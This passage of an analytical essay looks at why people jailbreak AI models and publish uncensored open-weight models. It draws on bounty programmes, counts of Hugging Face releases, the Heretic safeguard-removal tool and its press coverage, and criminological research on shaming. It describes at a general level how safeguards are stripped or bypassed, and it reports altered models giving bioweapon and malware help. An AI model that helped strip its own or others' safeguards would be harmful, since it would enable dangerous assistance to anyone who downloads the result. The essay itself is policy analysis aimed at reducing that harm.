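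Contests reward speed and skill without requiring a dangerous result. Inie and colleagues cite HackAPrompt, a worldwide competition with ten levels, each with different restrictions. Players almost always had to make the model print the same harmless phrase. Winners can show they beat a hard target, and spectators can see who did it first. The organisers also built a large dataset of jailbreaks from the entries, so a contest does not necessarily keep successful techniques secret.

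Companies pay bounties for dangerous jailbreaks, but usually require researchers to keep them secret. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes for jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and let the company grade their work by criteria they can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to discuss jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers publish on X instead. When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, most of the reaction on Hacker News was critical, and one user with a close interest in the subject called the agreement "a lot to ask".

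These agreements are useful because a criminal could use a published jailbreak before the company fixes it. The danger is much smaller after the fix, but winners still can't tell their peers what they did. A bounty therefore offers money to people who, judging by the interviews, mostly worked for free and wanted to be seen doing it well.

Anthropic opened a different channel when it restored Fable 5. Anyone can report a jailbreak that gets the model to help with hacking, without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and they are free to warn other developers whose models have the same flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to government pressure after the suspension. But the channel pays nothing and covers only one kind of danger on one model. A general technique like the one Pliny claimed to have would fall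 only partly within its scope, and several other large developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to take reports about any company's model, grade them by a published standard and set a deadline for repairs. The finder would get a bounty and also public credit, which jailbreakers seem to want. Security researchers have had something like this for ordinary software since 1988. Gleave runs a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in better reporting. Nobody has yet measured how many jailbreakers such a system would draw away from X.

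A developer can also stop forbidding things that don't matter. Pliny is known for extracting system prompts, the hidden instructions for how a chatbot should behave. Anthropic publishes its own and doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing them, so jailbreakers have little to boast about when they extract one.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks could instead encourage jailbreakers to publish their discoveries. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and considers how much the jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. A technique that is already public gets full marks on the last factor, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get none. That makes sense for deciding which flaw to fix first, but if jailbreakers treat the rating as a score, they could raise it by publishing.

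## Makers and sellers of uncensored models

Nobody can repair an uncensored model once people have downloaded it, whereas a jailbreak may stop working when the company updates its model. Makers usually post their models on Hugging Face, where each release carries a date and an account name, so researchers can count releases instead of relying on what makers say about themselves. The counts suggest that most makers publish because it has become easy and people want the models. Some of the best-known makers and sellers present their work as defiance, but there is little evidence that condemnation led them to release more.

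### The makers' reasons

The programmer Eric Hartford defended making uncensored models in a well-known 2023 essay, "Uncensored Models". He granted that refusals are good for general use because they stop a model from helping people make drugs or bombs. But he thought the models of the time reflected American, mostly progressive, values, and that people with other politics or religions deserved models that suited them. He also objected that refusals obstructed legitimate work, such as writing a novel with cruel characters. He argued that a computer should do what its owner wants, as a toaster or a knife does, and that developers who want to add their own restrictions need to start with a model that has none.

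Only Hartford's argument about ownership resembles reactance, but in it he objects to the model's refusals, and he could have made it even if nobody had criticised uncensored models. His remark about drugs and bombs shows that he had not reversed ordinary values in the way Albert Cohen thought gang boys did.

Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, later hired Hartford to make it a version of Dolphin, his family of uncensored models. In Thornton's terms, he may have turned subcultural esteem into money, though Venice could have chosen him simply because Dolphin worked well.

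Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, a German mathematician and programmer, sounded more defiant. In November 2025 he released Heretic, a free tool that automated the removal of safeguards. His aim was to keep unrestricted models available, according to PulseAugur's *The Financial Times has published an article about Heretic*. A year later, in a note quoted by The Free Press Journal, he wrote that in times like these people should be "proud to be labelled a heretic". This is much closer to Cohen's gang boys, because he treats an accusation as an honour. But he named the tool before the press covered it, so the coverage can't have given him the idea.

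Both men had reasons to describe their motives as principled, and neither can speak for the thousand or so other people who have published uncensored models.

### Three counts of different things

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found that at least 1,055 producers had deliberately removed safeguards from models, creating 3,471 uncensored originals. It also found 8,164 repackaged copies, an average of 2.4 per original. Most of the copies were compressed to run on ordinary computers.

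Two studies from 2025 reported much larger totals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, by Bahrad Sokhansanj of Drexel University, counted 8,608 uncensored models, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, by Lin, Li and colleagues, counted 11,598. The studies defined an uncensored model differently.

| Study | Total | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 3,471 | Models whose safeguards someone deliberately removed, without repackaged copies |
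| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | Model pages with a word such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" in their name, tags or description, including repackaged copies |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | Models without proper safeguards, including some that never had any |

The lower total in 2026 therefore doesn't mean that there were fewer uncensored models. 10a Labs found 12,360 items when it also counted repackaged copies, combinations of several models, and harmful training data. Sokhansanj's keywords could match a model made for role-playing games that still refuses dangerous requests. Lin and colleagues included Mistral 7B, the unmoderated model that accelerationists had celebrated, although nobody had removed any safeguards from it. It had more than 19 million downloads.

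The 10a Labs figure for originals is the most useful for judging how many people deliberately remove safeguards, but it is also the least thoroughly checked. The company used GPT-5 to sort the models and did not measure its error rate, whereas Lin and colleagues tested a random sample of 84 models and confirmed that all were uncensored. In Sokhansanj's tests, 20 modified models complied with unsafe requests 80 per cent of the time on average, compared with 19 per cent for unmodified models. The "uncensored" label is therefore usually accurate, but some of these models still refuse.

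Uncensored models are a small share of the models people use. Sokhansanj's 8,608 pages made up less than 0.5 per cent of the models on Hugging Face in September 2025. Together they had about 43 million recorded downloads, slightly more than one popular model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### What the releases suggest about motives

People who release uncensored models for prestige are likely to publish repeatedly and prefer models that are hard to uncensor, but lose interest once anyone can do it. Releases motivated by convenience are likely to increase when a tool makes the work easier or a good new model appears.

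The largest change in the 10a Labs data came with the release of Heretic. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before it and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. No models made with Heretic appeared in October 2025, but 132 did in November, more than half of that month's total. The number of producers grew from about 640 to at least 1,055, with about 92 newcomers a month, up from 29. 10a Labs did not track criticism of these models, but criticism could explain the jump only if it had surged just as Heretic came out.

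Heretic accounts for only part of the growth. Developers used it to make about 55 per cent of the new originals, or roughly 185 a month. The other 150 or so a month are still well above the earlier 89. Some of these may also be Heretic models whose makers didn't mention the tool, since a fifth of all originals have no information about how they were made. New open-weight models and growing public interest could explain the rest.

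Sixty-one per cent of producers published only one uncensored model. It looks as if they wanted a particular model or were trying something out, but the figure would also fit people who hoped for admiration, got none and gave up. Among people who used Heretic, an easier tool, 49 per cent stopped after one model, compared with 69 to 75 per cent of those who used more laborious retraining methods. Heretic's users were more likely to continue even though they had had less time to make a second model, and an easier tool shouldn't make an audience more generous with praise. Effort, rather than a lack of admiration, was therefore probably what stopped many of the others.

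Makers also seem to avoid models that are hard to uncensor. According to Sokhansanj, the share of uncensored models based on Microsoft's Phi family fell from 3.5 to 1.4 per cent after March 2025, even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions. He suspects that makers had found Phi's safeguards harder to remove. They apparently switched to easier models, whereas a jailbreaker would see a resistant model as a chance to impress people. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Phi may also have become less popular for ordinary uses.

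Sokhansanj found that earlier surges in uncensored models seemed to follow major releases of new open-weight models, and that growth slowed in 2025 when fewer notable ones came out. 10a Labs reports that Chinese models were the basis of 1 per cent of new uncensored releases in early 2024 and 55 per cent by the second quarter of 2025, mostly because of Alibaba's Qwen. Producers seem to have chosen Qwen because it was widely used, and show no particular preference for Chinese models. About 41 per cent of the models in the data are small enough to run easily on a home computer or laptop.

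Rebellion is even less necessary to explain why people repackage models. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the copies. The largest, mradermacher, takes requests from the public and had about 3,000 discussions on its request page. Another belongs to a student in Cyprus who had converted more than 26,000 models. This service converts nearly everything, and only 364 of its models were uncensored copies, so condemnation of uncensored models is very unlikely to have inspired it.

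Programmers who build applications also prefer convenience. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that used or recommended an uncensored model. Thirty per cent relied on Dolphin, largely because Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, offers it ready to install. The number of new applications began to rise in mid-2025, months before Heretic, as Ollama matured. Even so, 10a Labs classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious.

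Most of these programmers probably gained little esteem. GitHub users star projects they like or want to follow, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of about seven each. Applications for sexual role-play and stories averaged fewer than four. Some of their developers may have hoped for more, but 10a Labs describes most of these applications as small personal or community projects.

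The case for prestige as a motive is stronger among the most productive makers. Twenty-two accounts published 31 per cent of the originals, and one of them, MuXodious, used Heretic on models from 72 different families in 79 days. Other people made some 1,800 copies of the 192 originals by a maker called huihui-ai, more than nine per original, compared with about two per original for all other makers. Makers can see from such copying that people want their work. Like jailbreakers, Weidmann boasted of his speed, saying he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

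These makers may well enjoy their popularity with users, but that is different from esteem earned by offending outsiders. A maker whose models work well could be just as popular if no safety campaigner had heard of him. Sokhansanj's public dataset records when people published models and how many users liked them, so a researcher could check whether makers whose first model attracted likes were more likely to make another. To show that condemnation made a difference, the researcher would need to compare makers whom outsiders had criticised with equally popular ones whom they had ignored.

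### Heretic before and after the exposé

Critics were denouncing Heretic months before the best-known article about it. In early 2026, the French technology site Phonandroid published *IA : pourquoi Heretic représente l'un des plus grands dangers numériques*, which called the tool a technical feat but also possibly one of the greatest digital threats. The article also said the project was already gaining ground, and AIToolly's *Heretic* (2026) lists it among GitHub's trending projects on 9 February.

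The Financial Times published its investigation in late May 2026, and The Irish Times reprinted it as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Reporters used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes. Working with Alice, an AI safety group, they also found that altered models answered questions about biological weapons and produced malware and stories describing child abuse. Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, which users had downloaded 13 million times.

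The article was alarming, but it mainly reported what the software could do and did not urge readers to shun Weidmann. Alice hadn't told Google, Meta or GitHub about the findings beforehand. Google said that all open models face the problem. The article may have shamed Weidmann, but he kept his place on GitHub. GitHub said it bans material that directly supports attacks but allows code that could be used to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps security researchers.

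He announced the article himself on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. We would expect this from someone who gains status from outside criticism, but developers commonly share any coverage in a major newspaper.

The 10a Labs data end in March, so they can't show the exposé's effect, but star counts can give a rough idea of it. SourcePulse's *heretic by p-e-w* shows 21,748 stars in about the last week of May, and beam's *Is p-e-w/heretic still actively maintained?* (2026) shows 25,848 around 6 July. Both sites also give the number gained in the previous 30 days, which makes it possible to work out how the count changed between those dates.

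| Period in 2026 | New stars | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days to about 27 May | 1,819 | 61 |
| About 27 May to 6 June | 2,085 | 209 |
| 6 June to 6 July | 2,015 | 67 |

In the ten days or so after the exposé, Heretic gained stars more than three times as fast as before, then returned almost to its earlier pace. In the week before 6 July it gained only 35 a day. If it had continued at 61 a day, it would have gained about 610 stars in those ten days, so the burst added roughly 1,500 extra, or 7 per cent of its total. SourcePulse's count may have been a few days old, but even if it was a week old, the rate would still have doubled.

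This looks like a publicity effect, with many people learning of the tool at once and the interest soon fading. The newspaper may not have caused all of it, because AIToolly reports that Heretic was on GitHub's trending list again on 29 May. The list shows people projects that are already attracting attention, so it could have magnified the newspaper's effect or a separate surge. Starring a project also takes only one click, so a star doesn't show that anyone used the tool, let alone that they did so because someone disapproved.

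The number of models is a better measure of defiance, and its growth did not speed up. The 3,500 models that Weidmann reported in May had accumulated over a little more than six months, at about 550 a month. In late August, real_scoria, a user of the Polish site Wykop, put the total at more than 5,000 in *To narzędzie automatycznie usuwa cenzurę z modeli AI*, which implies roughly 500 a month since the exposé. Both totals are rounded and the second comes from a short forum post, so they could hide a modest change in either direction. A threefold increase like the one in stars would have brought the total to more than 8,000.

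Weidmann's figures are probably broader than those of 10a Labs, which imply that developers used Heretic to make fewer than 200 new original models a month up to March. He may have included repackaged copies, or production may have risen that spring.

Downloads grew much faster than the number of models. Head Topics' *Heretic-Entwickler Philipp Emanuel Weidmann ist tot* reports that, by Weidmann's own account, users had downloaded models made with Heretic from Hugging Face more than 100 million times by late 2026. The total had been 13 million in late May, so downloads averaged about 14 million a month after that, compared with two million a month before.

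Part of this increase comes simply from there being more models to download. Suppose that the number of Heretic models grew steadily to 3,500 in the first six months and to 6,500 in the next six, and that the average model attracted the same number of downloads each month. The average number available would have risen from 1,750 in the first period to 5,000 in the second, which would have produced about 37 million downloads in the second period, compared with the actual figure of about 87 million. The exposé may have led to some of the extra downloads, but better base models could have done so too. Hugging Face also counts repeated downloads by the same person, and Weidmann's two figures may not have covered the same set of models.

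The longer record of stars is just as ambiguous. Heretic had more than 43,000 by about the start of December, according to Head Topics' *Investigan muerte de creador alemán de Heretic en Bhopal, India*, so it had gained an average of nearly 120 a day since July. But some of those stars may have come from a German computer magazine's interview with Weidmann in October or the release of version 2.0 in early November. Monthly downloads for individual models would be more informative. If the exposé attracted users, models labelled as Heretic's should have gained downloads faster in June than similar uncensored models that the article did not mention.

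In July 2026 Weidmann announced, without saying why, that he expected to become "permanently unable to develop software". At the end of November he closed the project to further work and left its future to other programmers, as Newsbomb's *«Η μάχη για την ελευθερία της σκέψης»* reports. He died at the end of the same month, and according to Newsbomb nobody has confirmed a link between his death and his work. No evidence connects the closure to stigma, so it can't count as a success for condemnation. He defended the work in his last note, and the code is still public for others to develop.

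### Defiance as a selling point

Venice.ai sells uncensored models beside ordinary ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It commissioned a version of Dolphin from Hartford and announced it as the most uncensored model yet, with a reported refusal rate of 2.2 per cent. It also sells a model with "Heretic" in its name. This advertising might appeal to rebels, but a low refusal rate is also useful information for a novelist or security researcher who is tired of refusals. Since Venice offers both kinds of model, it doesn't depend on customers who despise safeguards.

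The start-up behind Abliteration.ai took its name from a common technique for removing safeguards. t3n's *KI ohne Grenzen* (2026) reports that the company deliberately removed the restrictions from its new model while OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing stricter ones after a series of hacking incidents. This contrast is good for its business, because some customers of the large companies will look elsewhere if those companies refuse more requests. That would be a drawback of strict safeguards, and safety campaigners could not prevent it by staying silent.

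A ban can also serve as an advertisement. The YouTuber PewDiePie, who has his own AI called Ajax, can tell his viewers that OpenAI has banned him twice. Viewers who dislike OpenAI might take this as a recommendation. But he had more than 100 million subscribers before he took up AI, so interest in Ajax is poor evidence that the bans made it popular.

Criminal sellers make more theatrical claims. By giving its service tiers diabolical names, Luciferus assures customers that nobody will lecture them. On GitHub, 10a Labs found a user who had named one hacking tool after a god (201 stars) and another after a hydra (25 stars). Despite their grand names, both tools ran on an old version of Dolphin, a model that anyone could download.

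Money is a plainer motive for some of these sellers. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites running on uncensored models and described one companion service, Muah.AI, with more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. If all 14,000 had paid, the service would have taken in about $280,000 a month. Most mainstream sellers have stayed out of this market. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for access to AI models. He did not establish whether reputation, legal risk or weak demand kept other uncensored models off it.

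Notoriety can drive a seller away as well as raise his standing. The seller of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals in 2023, closed it that year, citing the publicity. The coverage probably brought him customers, but it also made the business more dangerous for him, because someone who sells to criminals has to worry about police and about anyone who might reveal his name. Weidmann, by contrast, published lawful software under his own name and could share the newspaper article about it with his admirers.

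The trade continued after he left. 10a Labs found at least one copy of WormGPT on GitHub, and Lin and colleagues found experienced users on underground forums teaching newcomers to build replacements. Publicity may have scared him off but also given others the idea. It is unclear whether there would have been fewer imitators without the coverage, since free uncensored models were becoming easier to find.

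### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face closed access to GPT-4chan within days in 2022, but it has not done the same with most uncensored models. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that publishing these models violated the company's content policy, but that it acted only when users reported them. 10a Labs still found thousands in early 2026.

After 10a Labs collected its data, at least one large supplier, the account Triangle104, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. The account had published 936 repackaged copies, 11 per cent of the total, and its owner seems to have looked for models with words such as "uncensored" in their descriptions. Hugging Face may have removed the account and its models, or the owner may have deleted them, so their disappearance is uncertain evidence of stricter enforcement.

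Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had spread to five other large platforms, so removing them from Hugging Face would leave copies elsewhere. Original developers sometimes require users to log in before downloading a model. Sokhansanj points out that people who post altered versions often don't, so users may find the unofficial copy more convenient as well as less restricted.

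10a Labs thinks the repackagers are the weakest point in the supply, because so few accounts produce most of the copies. Losing mradermacher would certainly cause more disruption than losing a maker with one model. But repackaging is largely automatic, and if one account disappears, users can send their requests to another. When police seized booters, newcomers soon supplied many of the attacks. Counting new copies before and after Triangle104 vanished would be an easy way to check whether anyone replaced it as quickly.

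## Ways of objecting that confer less status

Publicly attacking a defiant developer can give them an insult to display, an audience, and free advertising for the model. Critics could try to avoid this by condemning the release instead of the person, wording the objection differently, sharing it with fewer people, or leaving it to someone the developer respects. Each of these changes could also make the objection a weaker deterrent.

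### Condemning the act and keeping the person

In *Shame and Modernity*, the criminologist John Braithwaite (1993) argues that shame prevents most crime, but that stigmatising shaming makes crime worse. It turns offenders into outcasts whom other people no longer respect and see only as criminals. This makes criminal subcultures more attractive to them, much as Howard Becker had argued. Reintegrative shaming condemns the deed within a relationship of respect, and ends with something that cancels the disgrace, such as an accepted apology.

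Police in Canberra tested the idea between 1995 and 2000. Offenders who agreed not to deny what they had done were randomly assigned to either court or a conference, where a trained officer brought them together with their families and any victim. The officer asked what had happened, whom it had affected, and what the offender should do to repair the harm.

| Offence | Offenders | Reoffending after a conference, compared with court |
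|---|---|---|
| Violence (under 30) | 110 | 38 fewer crimes per 100 offenders a year |
| Drink-driving | 900 | Higher |
| Property crime (under 18) | 238 | No clear difference, but worse on one measure |
| Shoplifting (under 18) | 135 | No clear difference |

The numbers of offenders come from CrimeSolutions' *Canberra Reintegrative Shaming Experiments*, and the figure for violence comes from *Recidivism Patterns in the Canberra Reintegrative Shaming Experiments (RISE)* (Sherman, Strang and Woods, 2000). The abstract of the 2000 report gives a small fall in reoffending for drink-drivers, but CrimeSolutions and the researchers' later review both report a rise.

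The review *Twelve experiments in restorative justice* (Sherman, Strang and colleagues, 2015) adds eight British tests. In Canberra, a conference replaced prosecution, so violent offenders may have done better because they avoided court. In Britain, conferences were held in addition to the usual proceedings, so avoiding court can't explain the results there. Reoffending fell at first in ten of the twelve tests, but in Canberra the benefit had disappeared after 15 years.

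Releasing a dangerous model is most like drink-driving, where conferences prevented no more reoffending than court did. A drunk driver endangers strangers but usually hurts nobody, and police caught these drivers through random breath tests, so no victim could come to the conference and describe the harm. A developer who has just posted a model has no victim to meet either, and Sherman and colleagues think offenders feel less remorse without one. The drink-drivers still felt more shame and guilt after a conference than after court, and thought the process fairer. A critic could likewise make a developer feel ashamed, and treat him fairly, without preventing his next release.

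Offenders said they felt more disapproved of in the conferences than in court, which the theory had not predicted. Braithwaite had treated stigma and reintegration as opposite ends of one scale, but he and his colleagues later accepted that someone can experience a lot of both. Harris (2006), in *Reintegrative Shaming, Shame, and Criminal Justice*, interviewed 720 of the drink-drivers and also found that disapproval affected their emotions in a more complicated way than the theory predicted. So critics can be respectful without hiding how strongly they disapprove.

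Respect may have reduced resentment more than it increased shame. Ten years later, violent offenders and drink-drivers assigned to a conference were about half a standard deviation less angry about their punishment than those assigned to court. The two groups differed much less in how ashamed they were. Between 48 and 67 per cent of each group answered the survey, so the angriest people may be missing.

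Woods (2009), in *Unpacking the Impact of Restorative Justice in the Rise Experiments*, sorted the Canberra offenders into six groups by criminal history and found that conferences appeared to backfire in the two groups with the largest shares of Aboriginal offenders. Later analysis suggested that two unusual cases accounted for this result, and the harm did not appear in the long-term follow-up, so it is doubtful that conferences harmed Aboriginal offenders in general.

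The London results are more encouraging about people who seem beyond persuasion. Among robbers with more than seven arrests a year, those due for a conference went an average of 316 days before their next offence, compared with 140 days for the others. But robbers with two to seven arrests a year reoffended sooner after a conference (219 days compared with 350), though this could be chance. Robbers and burglars who used both crack and heroin also reoffended sooner after a conference.

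All these offenders had accepted responsibility before anyone invited them to a conference, and those in London had also agreed to meet their victims. Yannic Kilcher denied having hurt anyone, so a conference with him could not have begun. The experiments provide good evidence about how to treat a developer who partly accepts that he did wrong, but little about how to treat one who is proud of it.

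### Wording that leaves a choice

Bessarabova (2010), in *The Dynamics of Reactance and Cognitive Structure*, tested forceful and mild messages about recycling. Unlike most experiments on reactance, hers included control groups and dealt with behaviour that mainly benefits other people. The forceful message boomeranged, moving readers' attitudes and intentions away from recycling.

This boomerang effect may not have lasted. Bessarabova measured some people's attitudes immediately and others' after one or two minutes, and concluded that reactance may not persist. Preparing a model for release takes much longer than that, so brief irritation is more likely to produce an angry reply than a release. But the reply could start a public quarrel that prolongs the irritation.

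She also tested a closing line reminding readers that the decision was theirs. In 2007, the communication researcher Claude Miller and his colleagues had found that such lines made readers of health messages feel less threatened. Bessarabova's results suggest that the line works better with a forceful message than with a mild one, which it may make less persuasive. A mild message provokes little reactance, so perhaps the line only reminds readers that they can ignore the advice.

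Telling a developer that the choice is his would also be odd if critics think he has no right to endanger strangers. They can more usefully leave him some freedom by explaining the danger and letting him decide whether to delay the release, restrict access or get the model tested. Connor Leahy gave way when he heard a convincing reason, but he had asked for one, so his case doesn't show that reasons work on developers who haven't.

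### Giving it less attention

In *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018), the media scholar Whitney Phillips argued that journalists who exposed far-right trolls often gave them the audience they wanted. She advised reporters to ask whether a story had already spread beyond the community where it started, because until then their coverage would do much of the spreading. The parents of a man killed in the 2012 cinema shooting in Aurora, Colorado, founded the No Notoriety campaign, which assumes that some killers want fame and asks news organisations to report mass killings without making the killer famous.

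That assumption is plausible, but it is much harder to show that leaving out names prevents killings. Some outlets will publish the name anyway, and mass killings are so rare and vary so much from year to year that a modest fall would be hard to detect. Phillips's evidence is limited too, because it describes how trolls and reporters behave without comparing stories that newspapers covered with similar ones they ignored.

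Silence makes most sense against people who want to be attacked, such as the regimes that Terman thinks provoke foreign criticism on purpose. The conflict researcher David Keen, in *When does shaming backfire?*, makes the same point about populist politicians, who would have less to exploit without the condemnation.

The AI cases suggest that silence would have modest benefits. By ignoring Heretic, the Financial Times could have prevented a short burst of curiosity but probably few releases. The tool was already popular among programmers when the newspaper covered it, so silence would have come late by Phillips's test.

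Silence also fails as soon as one person breaks it, and critics are as scattered as developers. Critics could more realistically discuss a release without naming it. Leaving out the model's name matters more than leaving out the developer's, because users need the model's name to find the files.

### Who should object

In *Personal and political shaming is running hot, yet it doesn't work*, Keen draws on several philosophers to suggest that shaming works best when a respected person expresses moderate disapproval to someone who has briefly departed from a value they share. He contrasts this with what he heard while studying the civil war in Sierra Leone. An aid worker told him that urging former fighters to show remorse could get you killed, and a local man said he had survived a rebel occupation by treating the rebels with conspicuous respect. These wartime anecdotes don't test who should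 deliver criticism.

Braithwaite discusses a more general explanation by the sociologist Norbert Elias, who thought people feel shame in front of those they depend on. Elias's example was Voltaire's mistress, the Marquise du Châtelet, who did not care about her servant's opinion. She let him see her naked in the bath and scolded him for pouring the hot water badly. Another historian doubts that such behaviour was common, but the principle fits developers well. A maker of uncensored models may not care what a professor thinks, but he needs the people who maintain his tools and the accounts that repackage his models.

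Some people are also better at this than others. Woods found that offenders rated certain Canberra officers as fairer from the officers' first conferences onwards, and that the other officers did not catch up as they gained experience. If critics differ in the same way, choosing who speaks to a developer may matter more than scripting what they say.

Insiders who object may be hard to find. The people whom a maker of uncensored models most respects often make such models themselves, and they are unlikely to tell him that removing safeguards is wrong. They might agree that he should not have hidden what the model does, or let it produce stories about child abuse. An insider's criticism is therefore most useful against acts that violate the community's values, and it may do nothing about a practice that the community is proud of.

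### What critics give up

Critics who say nothing may seem to approve. In *Shame and Pride Management*, Braithwaite, who developed the theory of reintegrative shaming, warns that societies that fail to communicate that environmental crime is shameful "will destroy the planet", though he adds that they must avoid creating business subcultures of resistance. A newcomer who sees thousands of uncensored models and no objections could reasonably conclude that nobody minds, much as many booter customers, before the British advertisements, seem to have thought attacks were legal.

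Public criticism also reaches people who can act on it, as it did with Cloudflare over Kiwi Farms and Hugging Face over GPT-4chan. Private reports are easier to ignore. xAI, for example, sent only an automated reply to a warning about a jailbreak. Critics can still contact a host privately first and go public if the host does nothing. They can usually inform lawmakers without naming anyone, because a law would cover the practice in general. But an employer can't act without knowing the developer's name, so critics who withhold it give up the threat to the developer's career.

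The third drawback is that softer language may deter ordinary developers less. The earlier example had five developers, each with a 10 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous model. Suppose harsh criticism cuts the chance to 5 per cent for four of them, while mild criticism cuts it only to 8 per cent for those four and leaves the fifth at 10 per cent. With mild criticism, the chance of at least one release is 1 − (0.92⁴ × 0.9), or about 36 per cent.

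| Criticism | Fifth developer's chance | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 36% |
| Harsh, with the average reaction | 12% | 28% |
| Harsh, with a defiant reaction | 30% | 43% |

The mild version is better only if harshness would raise the fifth developer's chance above about 21 per cent, roughly double what it was originally. If harsh language does deter the others more, critics who see no sign of a developer like him have little reason to soften it.

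Harsh condemnation may not work better than plain criticism. In experiments on reactance, forceful wording tends to persuade people slightly less, so any advantage must come from showing bystanders how seriously others take the matter. Critics can probably show that by saying plainly that a release was wrong, without insults or orders. Nobody has tested whether developers who read such criticism of others take it as seriously as a denunciation.

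### Rewriting a denunciation

Suppose a developer called Daniel Marsh has released a model called Ferryman. Both are invented. An angry critic writes:

> Daniel Marsh is a reckless attention-seeker with blood on his hands. His new model, Ferryman, will help anyone make a biological weapon. He must delete it today, and no decent engineer should ever work with him again. But what else can you expect from the open-weight crowd?

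A notice about the act might read:

> This week a developer published an open-weight model that answers dangerous questions the original model refused. That was wrong, because anyone can copy the model, nobody can recall it, and the people it might hurt had no say. We have sent our test results to the developer and the hosting company, and have asked him to withdraw the model while specialists check them. None of us will contribute to the project while the model is public. If he withdraws it, we will say so here and be glad to work with him again. We publish open-weight models ourselves and maintain software that many other developers use.

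The notice leaves out both names and the mention of biological weapons, because together a malicious reader could use them to learn what to download and why. Warning labels made video game covers more attractive in experiments. The host still gets the details privately. If Ferryman were already famous, leaving out its name would achieve little and make the notice harder to understand.

The sentence "That was wrong" still expresses disapproval. The Canberra conferences made offenders feel strongly disapproved of, and violent offenders still did better there than those sent to court. The insults are left out because they condemn Marsh as a person. "Blood on his hands" is also false if nobody has used the model to hurt anyone, which would give his supporters an easy reply.

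The revised notice replaces the order to delete the model with a request and reasons. The evidence for this change is consistent, but the average effect is small. The request is also easier to accept, since Marsh can withdraw the model during a check without admitting that he should never have made it. The notice doesn't tell him that the choice is his, because Bessarabova's results suggest that saying so could weaken an already mild message.

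The lifelong boycott matters most for deterrence, because losing collaborators is a real penalty. The notice keeps some of that penalty but ties it to the project, so Marsh can end it by withdrawing the model. A permanent boycott would give him no reason to withdraw it, and might leave him with only people who admire the release for company. The notice's promise to work with him again is a form of what Braithwaite calls reintegration. Sherman and colleagues report that young offenders in Canberra reoffended less when observers had seen more solidarity and reintegration at their conferences. This is only a correlation, and offenders who already meant to reform may have made their conferences friendlier.

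The remark about "the open-weight crowd" insults thousands of people who had nothing to do with Ferryman. Keen gives the example of Hillary Clinton calling half of Donald Trump's supporters a "basket of deplorables", a label that some of them adopted with pride. After the 2016 election, Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, interviewed 100 Trump supporters, and many told him that shaming them was helping Trump. People may misjudge what changed their minds, but critics gain too little from the remark to justify the risk.

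In the last sentence of the notice, the critics tell Marsh that they share his belief in publishing models and that he may need their software. This is useful only if it is true, so a safety campaigner who had never released a model would have to find someone else to sign, and might not find anyone.

The notice is duller than the denunciation, so fewer people will share it. That limits the publicity for Ferryman, but it means fewer developers will learn that anyone objected. Marsh could also repost the notice with a link to the model. The critics can publish the names later if Marsh and the host ignore them, whereas they can't withdraw a denunciation once people have copied it.
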